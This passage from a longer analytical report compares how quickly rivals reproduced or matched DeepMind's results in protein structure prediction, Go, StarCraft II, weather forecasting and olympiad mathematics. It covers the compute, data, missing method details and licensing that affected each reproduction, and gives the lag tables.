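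These programs also use evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Researchers can therefore compare related proteins from many species to find which parts of the chain lie close together. They call a table of these sequences a multiple sequence alignment, and a developer may need millions of such tables.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind contest held every two years. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the laboratory results, so a team can't tune its program to the answers or show only its successes.

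### RoseTTAFold and what outsiders knew

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 contest in November 2020 but gave few details of the method. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew that the program took in an alignment, used attention (a technique that weighs how much each part of the input matters to every other part) and produced a structure directly. They did not know the specific architecture, how DeepMind scored errors during training, or what else it had changed in the training process.

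Researchers at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold from this outline. They published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method, so the project roughly tests what a rival could build from a demonstration and a few hints. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold had an average TM-score of about 80, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match in shape. Its developers also had an easier task than DeepMind because they were working after the contest had ended.

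RoseTTAFold may have taken less computing to train than AlphaFold 2 or more, depending on how its team used 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs over four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. That estimate implies that each GPU had a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second, but the V100's Tensor Cores can do 120 trillion. If the team used those cores at the 30 per cent efficiency that Epoch AI assumes, RoseTTAFold took nearly twice as much computing as AlphaFold 2. We therefore can't tell whether more computing would have closed the gap.

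### What OpenFold had to rebuild

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for running it. Anyone could now make predictions as good as DeepMind's, so most biologists had no reason to build their own version. But DeepMind did not release the training code or much of the training data, so nobody else could retrain the program for new problems. DeepMind created AlphaFold-Multimer by retraining the program on groups of proteins that bind together. It became the best program for predicting the structures of these complexes.

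Academic and industrial researchers founded OpenFold in early 2022 to fill this gap, according to Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models*. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) describe how they rebuilt the missing parts and trained the whole model from scratch.

DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 partly on laboratory structures and partly on predicted ones, a technique called self-distillation. To recreate the predicted part, the OpenFold team filtered about 15 million public alignments down to the 270,262 that seemed most informative. DeepMind had kept 355,993 from the same database. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that they filtered the alignments differently because DeepMind's description of the first step was ambiguous. They then used AlphaFold 2 to predict a structure for each alignment they had kept, and added about 132,000 laboratory structures.

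OpenFold therefore learned partly from AlphaFold 2's predictions. Its success shows that a team could reproduce the result with DeepMind's published method, code and weights, but not that the team could have done so without them.

Training was also unreliable. The team measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby atoms match those in the real structure. Most training runs quickly reached about 0.83, but some got stuck between 0.30 and 0.35. In one set of five runs, two improved quickly, two improved late and one never improved. The researchers could not determine whether the problem was in their code or in AlphaFold 2's design. A team with enough compute for only one run might have concluded from a failure that it had copied something wrongly.

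AlphaFold 2's training process capped the main measure of error in about 90 per cent of batches (the groups of examples that a model learns from at each step). Early in training, the error of nearly every prediction is far above the cap, so the model learns little from those batches. The team later fixed this by applying the cap to about 90 per cent of the examples within each batch instead, so that the model could learn from every batch. All 15 runs with this change improved quickly.

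The finished model matched AlphaFold 2 on nearly 200 recently solved structures and on the proteins from CASP15, the 2022 contest. Training took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or about seven weeks on 44 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. The model reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy after only 1,500 GPU-hours, less than a day and a half. A follower with the right design can therefore get fairly close with little computing, but the remaining accuracy takes nearly all of the training.

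The amount of data mattered less than the design. When the team trained a version on 1,000 protein chains, less than 1 per cent of the usual laboratory data, it scored 0.64. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, the best program at the 2018 contest, had a median score of 0.62, though on different proteins, after training on more than 100,000 chains. So the design was probably the most valuable thing followers lacked before July 2021, when DeepMind shared it.

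### Fast copying or slow matching

The lag behind AlphaFold 2 depends on the end date.

| Event | Date | Lag from November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold appears, with about 80 against 90 on TM-score | July 2021 | 7½ months |
| OpenFold finishes training and matches AlphaFold 2 | Mid-2022 at the earliest | At least 1½ years |
| OpenFold's authors publish the match in a peer-reviewed journal | May 2024 | 3½ years |

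The middle date is uncertain because Ahdritz and colleagues say only that OpenFold was still training for much of CASP15.

Epoch AI cites RoseTTAFold as evidence of fast copying and says that its developers, a University of Washington team, got "pretty close". This is reasonable for Epoch AI's question, which was whether laboratories with little computing power can pick up a leader's ideas. The team clearly did. If DeepMind had published nothing in July 2021, biologists would have found RoseTTAFold very useful.

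By a strict test of parity, rivals took at least twice as long to match AlphaFold 2 as they did by a looser one, even with a great deal of help from DeepMind. Nobody knows how long a rival would have needed with only the demonstration and the early hints, because DeepMind published its method seven and a half months after the demonstration, and rivals then had little reason to continue without it.

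### AlphaFold 3's lead at launch

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. The program starts from random positions for the atoms and refines them step by step. Different random starts, or seeds, can lead to different structures, so the program produces several candidates and ranks them by a confidence score it calculates for each.

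With AlphaFold 3, DeepMind described the method but at first withheld the code. It released the code after hundreds of scientists signed a petition, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, and it still does not allow commercial use of the program.

AlphaFold 3's lead varied greatly between tasks. On the PoseBusters set of small-molecule problems, it placed 76 per cent of the molecules within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the right position. *Beyond rigid docking* gives 42 per cent for RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an academic program that also handles many kinds of molecule. For antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders, *Exploring AlphaFold 3 for CD47 Antibody-Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 62.9 for AlphaFold 3, up from 29.6 for AlphaFold-Multimer. The gain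 for protein complexes of all kinds was much smaller, from 67.5 to 76.6.

Blind testing confirmed that the last of these leads was small. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than programs based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein complexes. The difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 produce a very large number of candidates. Rivals therefore matched AlphaFold 3 on this task at the first contest after its launch, but only by using DeepMind's older program. AlphaFold 3 had a clearer advantage on antibodies and small molecules.

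### Claims of parity and independent results

Several teams announced alternatives within months. The table lists what the developers said alongside later evidence. Most dates are for the first public paper or release.

| Program and developer | Date | Lag from May 2024 | Developer's description | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3, Baidu | 2024 | Under 8 months | Comparable accuracy | AlphaFold 3 ahead on most tasks |
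| Chai-1, Chai Discovery | October 2024 | 5 months | 77% against 76% on PoseBusters | AlphaFold 3 ahead on most tasks |
| Boltz-1, MIT | November 2024 | 6 months | AlphaFold 3's general design, with changes | AlphaFold 3 ahead on most tasks |
| Protenix, ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 months | "Comprehensive reproduction" | Close, but not full parity |
| OpenFold3-preview, OpenFold | October 2025 | 17 months | The only model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules | Developers still working towards full parity |
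| Protenix-v1, ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 months | Better than AlphaFold 3 under equal conditions | AlphaFold 3 ahead on small molecules and on antibodies with many seeds |
| OpenFold3-preview2, OpenFold | March 2026 | 22 months | Near parity | Same gaps, by OpenFold's own tests |

The first broad check was FoldBench, a 2025 set of test problems that excluded anything very similar to the programs' training data. EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3's predictions been validated?* reports that AlphaFold 3 was the most accurate on most tasks. It placed 64.9 per cent of small molecules correctly, nearly ten percentage points more than Boltz-1, which came second. So Chai-1's one-point lead on PoseBusters didn't mean it had matched AlphaFold 3 in general.

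AlphaFold 3's accuracy also fell as small molecules became less similar to those in its training data. In another study, researchers altered proteins so that a molecule could no longer bind at its usual site, but AlphaFold 3 still predicted that it would bind there. A rival could match AlphaFold 3's scores by memorizing similar structures equally well, so tests that exclude familiar cases are better evidence that it has caught up.

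Later work on antibodies reached a similar conclusion. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 with 20 seeds for each problem. AlphaFold 3 generally did best on all three kinds of immune-system complex tested.

Reviewers disagree about whether Boltz-2, which the MIT team released in June 2025, matches AlphaFold 3. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes it as notably better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. EMBL-EBI identifies antibodies as the area where Boltz-2 trails, and *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below AlphaFold 3 overall. The first account implies that Boltz-2 caught up 13 months after AlphaFold 3's launch, while the other two imply that it never did.

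OpenFold's reports on its own work are more persuasive because OpenFold admits shortcomings in them. It called its first preview the only model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, but listed full parity on all kinds of molecule among the features still to come (OpenFold, 2025). For the second preview, OpenFold released all the training data as well as the code and weights. This version scored slightly above AlphaFold 3 on some of FoldBench's tests of proteins, DNA and RNA and slightly below it on others, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

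AlphaFold 3 kept its lead on small molecules. On antibodies, it gained more from extra seeds, up to 1,000 per problem, than OpenFold's program or Protenix-v1. OpenFold concluded that no reproduction had fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule. In its March 2026 announcement, the OpenFold Consortium called the new version competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks and named antibodies as a priority for improvement.

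### The antibody tests of 2026

Three newer programs followed in 2026. ByteDance published a paper on Protenix-v2 in April, Candido and colleagues published one on ESMFold2 in June, and Aureka AI published one on OpenDDE in July. Tamarind Bio, a company that gives scientists online access to such programs, ran all three on two sets of antibody problems. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives the percentage of problems in which each program's prediction of how the antibody binds its target was at least acceptable.

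| Program | FoldBench | Elofsson/Fromm set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE v1 | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenDDE, antibody version | Not given | 68.2% |

Tamarind describes the second set as stricter because it excludes structures released after September 2021 from the training data. The newer programs had large leads on FoldBench but smaller ones on this set, where Protenix-v2 fell behind AlphaFold 3.

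Tamarind sells access to these models, so it benefits if customers think they are better than AlphaFold 3. However, it reported the result that was unfavourable to Protenix-v2, and says it was sceptical at first because many earlier claims of this kind had failed. A more serious weakness is that it used a published FoldBench score for AlphaFold 3 instead of running the model itself, so differences in the alignments or the number of seeds could explain part of the gap.

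Such differences can change a score by several points. OpenDDE's own paper, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), reports 70.0 per cent on FoldBench's antibodies, six points less than Tamarind found. A six-point gap couldn't explain leads of 19 to 28 points. Chance is also unlikely to explain them, since the FoldBench test had 172 antibody–target interfaces.

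The second test is much less conclusive. Tamarind does not say how many problems it used, but all five percentages fit a total of 110. If so, the antibody version of OpenDDE solved 75, AlphaFold 3 solved 67 and Protenix-v2 solved 64. The newer programs' gaps of eight and three problems from AlphaFold 3 could easily be luck, so this test shows them roughly level with it.

OpenDDE's developers also tested it on 164 newly released antibody complexes. It succeeded on 66.4 per cent of the interfaces, against 51.0 per cent for ESMFold2 and 50.0 per cent for Protenix-v1. Using new structures reduces the risk that they were in a program's training data, but OpenDDE's developers chose the test themselves.

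No peer-reviewed study seems to have confirmed Tamarind's results yet. The best estimate is that open programs overtook AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench's antibodies after about two years and roughly matched it on the other set. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, says that open programs also roughly match or rival AlphaFold 3 on standard small-molecule tests. AlphaFold 3 was still ahead there in OpenFold's comparison two months earlier.

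### Missing details and silent errors

Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that AlphaFold 3's creators knew of some necessary adjustments that were not in the code or the published papers. Collins found the same kind of tacit knowledge among laser builders, although the teams reproducing AlphaFold 3 also had a long written description. EMBL-EBI reports that the Protenix team had to settle ambiguous passages and correct typographical errors in that description.

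Teams reproducing AlphaFold also made their own mistakes. Those in OpenFold's first preview were hard to notice because the program still ran and gave reasonable structures. To check whether two parts of a structure belonged to the same chain, the code multiplied the chains' identification numbers instead of comparing them. A separate error made the set of atoms used to judge the program's confidence change with the quality of the prediction.

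A programmer who converted seven of these models to run in a single package met the same problem. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* warns that the models number amino acids differently and store pairs of them in different orders, and that a mistake in either produces no error message. If several small faults each reduce accuracy slightly, a team may know that its copy is worse than the original without knowing what to fix.

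### Data and the ranking of candidates

The raw data were public, but turning them into a training set was a large project. For its second preview, OpenFold assembled alignments for about 13 million proteins and predicted two structures for each, keeping the one with the higher confidence. It also predicted about 125,000 RNA structures. After training the model on these RNA structures, the team found that software on one type of chip had made some of them less chemically realistic.

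OpenFold's program also had trouble ranking its candidate structures. In the small-molecule tests, OpenFold compared the candidate each program ranked first with the best one it produced, which can be identified only by someone who knows the correct structure. OpenFold's program trailed AlphaFold 3 by less on the second measure, because it often produced a good structure but ranked a worse one first.

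OpenDDE also sometimes produces an acceptable structure but fails to rank it first. On FoldBench's antibodies, its top-ranked structure was acceptable in 70.0 per cent of cases, but at least one of its candidates was acceptable in 81.9 per cent. With hundreds of seeds, at least one candidate was acceptable in more than 90 per cent of cases. Better ranking could improve accuracy by more than the difference between OpenDDE and ESMFold2 on Tamarind's FoldBench test. Ranking also helps explain why rivals' programs could look close to AlphaFold 3 in some comparisons and well behind it in others.

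### Computing power

A shortage of computing power probably delayed academic teams more in reproducing AlphaFold 3 than AlphaFold 2. OpenFold trained its second AlphaFold 3 preview on 256 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and thanked several companies and laboratories for providing computing power. OpenDDE took about 414,000 GPU-hours, roughly eight times as many as OpenFold's copy of AlphaFold 2. At $2 per GPU-hour, OpenDDE would cost about $830,000 and the AlphaFold 2 copy about $100,000. A company can easily afford the larger sum, but few university laboratories can, particularly if they expect to need several attempts.

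Still, computing power doesn't explain the order in which rivals appeared. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 eleven months before OpenFold's first preview. OpenFold also had a harder goal, an exact reproduction with all its training data public, while the MIT team was free to change the design.

Some programs overtook AlphaFold 3 by means other than finding its missing details. OpenDDE's developers made the main part of the network about three times as large, which took about nine times as much computation to run. They compared several programs and found that those with more training generally did better on antibodies. The comparison covers only a few models with different designs and data, so it can't show how much of OpenDDE's gain came from size. It does suggest followers could make up for some missing know-how with a larger model, once they had enough computing power for one.

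### The effect of licences

DeepMind's licence let anyone run AlphaFold 2, so rivals had less reason to rebuild it. But its ban on commercial use of AlphaFold 3 gave drug companies and start-ups a strong reason to build or support an alternative. Science News reports that, before OpenFold3's official release, five drug companies agreed to train it jointly on their private data. Only about 2 per cent of the public structures include a druglike molecule, so those private collections could eventually give rivals data that AlphaFold 3 lacked.

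The licence also makes it harder to find out whether rivals have matched AlphaFold 3. *BioEmu2* (2026) left AlphaFold 3 out of its comparisons for licensing reasons, and *IntFold* (2025) took AlphaFold 3's scores from an earlier benchmark for the same reason. OpenFold had to get AlphaFold 3's antibody results from an academic collaborator. According to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), only DeepMind distributes the weights. A company such as Tamarind therefore can't easily do the most useful test, a side-by-side run of the original and the copies with the same alignments and number of seeds.

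### Isomorphic Labs and a private successor

By the time open programs overtook AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind, claimed to have a much better system. It announced the system, IsoDDE, on 10 February 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). On the hardest cases in a small-molecule test called Runs N' Poses, IsoDDE succeeded half the time, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026). Buntz reports a success rate of about 76 per cent on FoldBench's antibodies, against 48 per cent for AlphaFold 3.

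Isomorphic published a 27-page report on IsoDDE but not the code, the weights or enough of the method for others to reproduce it. Scientific American, reprinting an article from Nature, reported that developers of open programs were "left guessing" how to get similar results. They had been in much the same position after AlphaFold 2's demonstration in 2020, but this time nobody expected the full method to be published later. In November, Isomorphic raised $5 billion and still described IsoDDE as proprietary (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

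OpenDDE's developers claimed in July 2026 to have matched IsoDDE, five months after its announcement. Tamarind's FoldBench result of 76.1 per cent supports the claim, since it equals Isomorphic's figure. But the developers' own result was only 70.0 per cent, and their chart of antibody accuracy shows OpenDDE below IsoDDE. They concentrated on proteins and do not claim to have matched IsoDDE on small molecules. If Isomorphic's figures are right, it has regained its lead on small molecules, and by December 2026 rivals had gone at least ten months without matching it.

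Those figures come only from the company, and The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated them. One of Isomorphic's best examples is cereblon, a protein on which researchers had recently found a second, hidden binding site. IsoDDE located both sites from the protein's sequence alone. But the laboratory result already existed, so this was not a blind prediction like a CASP entry.

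IsoDDE's announcement therefore doesn't yet count as a public demonstration by the standard used for the other cases, so there is no firm date from which to measure how long rivals take to match it. AlphaFold 3's first users could submit their own problems to DeepMind's website and check the answers. Isomorphic could allow a similar check without revealing its method. DeepMind similarly revealed little about how AlphaFold 2 worked in November 2020, but CASP's assessors had already compared its predictions with structures that nobody outside the laboratories that determined them had seen.

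## Go, StarCraft, weather and mathematics: how fast DeepMind's other results were matched

Rivals matched DeepMind's results in Go, weather forecasting and olympiad mathematics within about a year. In the video game StarCraft II, nobody seems to have matched DeepMind on the same test in more than seven years. These four results are a useful check on a list of slow cases, because someone looking for slow imitation would pick AlphaFold and ignore most of DeepMind's other famous results. They aren't a random sample, though, since all four are celebrated successes.

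### AlphaGo and Tencent's Fine Art

Go is a board game with about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for a computer to search exhaustively. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind published AlphaGo's method and disclosed that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, the previous October. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human experts' games and then from playing itself. Rivals therefore had a description of the method before March, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

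On 28 January a vice-president of the Chinese internet company Tencent asked an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, whether he could build a Go program, according to an interview in Synced (2017). By 4 March Tencent had a demonstration version that played like an intermediate amateur, and by the end of the month it had assembled a team, which had 13 members a year later. The program, Fine Art, beat its first professional on 23 August and won five of six games against South Korea's top player in November. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90 per cent of its games against national and world champions. Liu said that its design "more or less follows" the AlphaGo paper, with some additions by Tencent.

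Tencent's lag was 11 months if the test is beating the best human players about as reliably as AlphaGo beat Lee. Fine Art played these games on Tencent's own website, where professionals may have taken less care than Lee did in front of the world's press. But Quartz reports that it won ten games in a row against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (Yang, 2017) reports that Fine Art also won a 30-entrant Tokyo tournament for Go programs in March 2017, beating the Japanese program DeepZenGo in the final.

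DeepMind had declined an invitation to that tournament, so the two programs did not meet. According to an American Go Association report, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought Fine Art and DeepZenGo had reached about ninth dan, the top professional rank. Lee, whom AlphaGo had beaten, held the same rank, so DeepMind's own chief executive rated the rival programs close to Lee's level.

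In January 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 60 online games against leading professionals, including three against Ke, and lost none. Tencent had matched the March 2016 version but probably not the one DeepMind was using by then.

### Why a published method still needed thousands of chips

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A search then uses those estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. The program plays games against itself this way, then trains the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game, which makes later searches stronger.

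A follower that understood all this still had to produce the games. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, worked out the cost within days of the paper's appearance. A good consumer graphics card took him 9.3 seconds per move, against DeepMind's 0.4. DeepMind had used 29 million games, and he assumed 200 moves in each:

29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 1,700 years

Pascutto had first guessed seven years because the paper mentioned 64 GPUs, but those GPUs only trained the network, and DeepMind had not stated how many machines played the games. In *Zero performance*, a reply on the mailing list where Pascutto posted his estimate, David pointed out that Pascutto seemed to have measured the larger of DeepMind's two networks, which would double the time.

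The smaller network was much easier to match. It needed 4.9 million games, according to slides from Facebook AI Research, and it had already beaten the version of AlphaGo that played Lee. With half the time per move, one graphics card would need about 145 years to produce that many games, and 500 cards would need three and a half months. Pascutto had hoped for 80 volunteers at best, but after he released his program, Leela Zero, on 25 October 2017, more than 500 computers were usually connected to the project. Home computers vary in speed and their owners switch them off, so the work took longer than this calculation would predict. But by April 2018, Leela Zero was the strongest Go program available for public download.

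Facebook used its own machines instead. Tian and Zitnick (2018) say in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that the company began its reimplementation early that year. On 2 May it released the code and a trained model that had beaten four of the world's top 30 players 14–0. The model ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, while the humans had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero 198–2. Facebook had first announced a score of 200–0, but replayed the games after finding that a fault in its set-up had given Leela Zero too little time.

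That was six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. But Facebook's engineers had changed the code during training, so nobody could repeat the run. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a clean second run, which used 2,000 GPUs to play about 20 million games. The new model reached superhuman strength after nine days. When training finished after 16 days, it was winning 60 per cent of its games against the earlier model, which had meanwhile extended its record against the humans to 20–0. If matching requires a training run that others can repeat, the lag is 16 months.

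Facebook also had to guess several settings. DeepMind had not stated its value for virtual loss, which stops parallel searches from crowding onto the same move. When Tian and colleagues set it to 0.1, the program won only 22 per cent of its games against a version with the usual value of 1. They could find a good value by testing one setting at a time, so missing details of this kind are much easier to work out than the interdependent choices in Rivkin's model.

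*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a later program that became stronger than Facebook's final model after training with about a fiftieth of the computing.

| Program | Chips playing games | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days to the final model | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs in all | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

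One of Wu's improvements was to extract more information from each game. AlphaGo Zero's network learned only who had won, so a loss did not show which part of the board it had misjudged. KataGo's network also learned to predict who would own each of the 361 points at the end. This helped Wu match the result with a few dozen GPUs, as did ideas and programs that had appeared since DeepMind's paper.

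AlphaZero, in the table, is the more general version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind described in December 2017. It learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

No rival has shown parity in a direct match, because DeepMind did not release its Go programs. Tian and colleagues call their model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks but don't claim to have matched the larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days and beat the 2017 champion version of AlphaGo 89–11. Matches against humans show that several groups had programs far above the best professionals within months. In January 2018 Fine Art gave professionals a two-stone head start and still won 30 of 34 games,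 according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. That April another Tencent program, PhoenixGo, beat Fine Art in the final of a tournament in which Leela Zero came third. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that PhoenixGo used AlphaGo Zero's design and that Tencent released the trained network.

### StarCraft II and the missing rematch

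StarCraft II is harder than Go in several ways. Players build bases and can command hundreds of units in real time, but they see the enemy only where they have units of their own. Each player also picks one of three races with different units and strategies. In January 2019 DeepMind showed AlphaStar beating two professionals 5–0 each, playing one race on one map. In October it reported a much stronger result, that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's official ladder, with all three races.

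DeepMind published AlphaStar's method but not the trained programs. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, then trained in a league. The league's main programs learned to beat any opponent, while others, called exploiters, learned to find the main programs' weaknesses.

Tencent tried to copy AlphaStar with much less hardware. Its system, described in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), processed training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and generated it at a seventy-third. AlphaStar's hardware was split among three races, while Tencent trained only Zerg, so AlphaStar processed data about ten times as fast per race. Tencent's first copy failed because, in every run, the main program settled within days on one of two early attacks and stopped discovering other strategies.

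Han and colleagues then started their exploiters from different styles of human play, so that the main program met a wider range of opponents. They also taught it basic rules, such as which building a unit requires, so it didn't have to discover them by trial and error. After 57 days on 144 GPUs, the new version beat two players from the Master league 24–0 and two Grandmasters 11–1. AlphaStar had trained for 44 days on 3,072 TPU cores.

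Tencent came close to matching DeepMind's first demonstration after 22 months. Both programs played one race on one map, and neither had to move a camera around the map as a person does. But they faced different opponents, and a dozen games against two Grandmasters is a small sample. Tencent did not match AlphaStar's October 2019 results. Tencent's program played one race and had no official rank, because Han and colleagues could not enter the ladder without permission from Blizzard, the game's publisher.

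Other teams also appear not to have reached Grandmaster on the official ladder with all three races. Han and colleagues mention a program for the Terran race that won some exhibition games against professionals, but note that its developers left many details unclear. DI-star, a later open-source program, focused on Zerg-against-Zerg games. The developers of ROA-Star claimed in 2023 to have trained a superhuman program with far less hardware than AlphaStar used.

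Loss of interest probably explains much of the gap. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs to reproduce a Go program and released the result for free, but no company seems to have put comparable resources into StarCraft after 2019. A StarCraft program had little commercial value, and the first one to reach Grandmaster had already received the publicity. The teams that did try mostly wanted to see how well they could do with less hardware, rather than to repeat DeepMind's result.

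A lack of attempts doesn't explain the whole lag, since Tencent's first copy was a real attempt and it failed. That failure shows that AlphaStar's published method was hard to reproduce with a tenth of the hardware per race. Nobody appears to have tried it with all of the hardware, so whether it would have worked is unknown. The lag is therefore longer than seven years, but most of that time is little evidence of how hard AlphaStar was to match.

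### GraphCast and Pangu-Weather

In weather forecasting, by contrast, several companies were working on the same problem at the same time. Conventional forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. GraphCast, which DeepMind described in December 2022, instead learned from ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It uses recent weather to predict the weather six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in gives a ten-day forecast after 40 steps.

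*GraphCast* (2022) reports that DeepMind's weather program produces a forecast for the whole world in under a minute. The program was more accurate than the best conventional system of its type on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had announced a similar program, Pangu-Weather, seven weeks before DeepMind. It learned from the same archive, worked at the same resolution and also beat conventional forecasts, so Huawei reached that mark first of the two. DeepMind could not have copied the program in seven weeks, so both companies must have started well before either announcement. Nvidia had also shown a program at that resolution in February 2022.

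DeepMind did lead in accuracy, though again only briefly. It later reported that GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on 99 per cent of the 252 measures that Huawei had published. In April 2023 researchers in Shanghai reported that their program, FengWu, was more accurate than GraphCast on 80 per cent of 880 measures, which puts the lag at under four months. Each team made its own comparison, but both used the same public archive, which made their claims easier for other researchers to check.

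Rivals needed neither private data nor an enormous machine to match GraphCast. DeepMind trained it on 32 TPUs for about four weeks. That is roughly two and a half TPU-years, compared with 41 for AlphaZero, although GraphCast's chips were much newer. DeepMind then released the program, so forecasters could adapt it instead of building their own. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes an adaptation to Canada's weather data. The European centre nevertheless built its own system, AIFS, and described it in 2024.

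### From silver to gold at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils, with six problems that require full proofs. DeepMind announced on 25 July 2024 (the date given in *From Solvers to Research*, 2026) that two of its programs had together reached silver-medal standard. They were one point short of a gold medal, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics.

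AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry by combining a language model with a program that makes logical deductions. DeepMind's mathematicians had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) described the geometry program the following February, but DeepMind did not publish AlphaProof's full method until after the 2025 contest.

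At that contest, in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the same score. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so OpenAI's did not copy AlphaProof's approach. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its proofs, so OpenAI's result was checked less independently.

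Aristotle, a program that also works in Lean, was a closer match in method. *Aristotle* (2025) reports formally verified solutions to the same five problems. Such proofs don't depend on a grader's judgment, but people still translated the problems by hand, and a mistake in translation could make a problem easier. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which appeared the same month, claims that existing models could reach gold if a program repeatedly checked and revised their proofs. It reports that leading models on their own had failed to win even bronze. The test took place after the problems were public, which makes the claim weaker than a result from the contest.

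OpenAI therefore matched the silver-medal result at most 12 months after DeepMind. The actual lag may have been shorter, because the olympiad offers new problems only once a year. If OpenAI had reached silver standard in October 2024, it would still have had to wait until July 2025 to show it on the same kind of test. It also beat DeepMind's 2024 score, so it had probably reached that level earlier.

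### Five lags compared

The table treats AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as separate demonstrations and uses the stricter October 2019 test for StarCraft.

| Demonstration | First credible match | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Fine Art, February 2017 | Beating champions regularly | 11 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 14–0 against top professionals | 6½ months |
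| AlphaStar, October 2019 | None found | Grandmaster with all three races | Over 7 years |
| GraphCast, December 2022 | FengWu, April 2023 | Accuracy on the same weather archive | Under 4 months |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | OpenAI's model, July 2025 | Medal standard at the olympiad | At most 12 months |

Rivals caught up fastest where they had public data and needed only modest computing power. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's method was public but required millions of new games. Facebook could afford to generate them within months, while Pascutto had to recruit volunteers. Mathematics fits the pattern less well. OpenAI caught up without AlphaProof's full method, and how much data and computing power it used is not public, so a large budget may have let it catch up, as public data did for rivals in weather forecasting.

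The five lags average about two years if StarCraft is counted as seven years. Without StarCraft, the average is about eight months. Hardly anyone was trying to repeat the full StarCraft result, so an average lag can make low demand look like technical difficulty.

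## Language models: measured lags from GPT-3 to 2026

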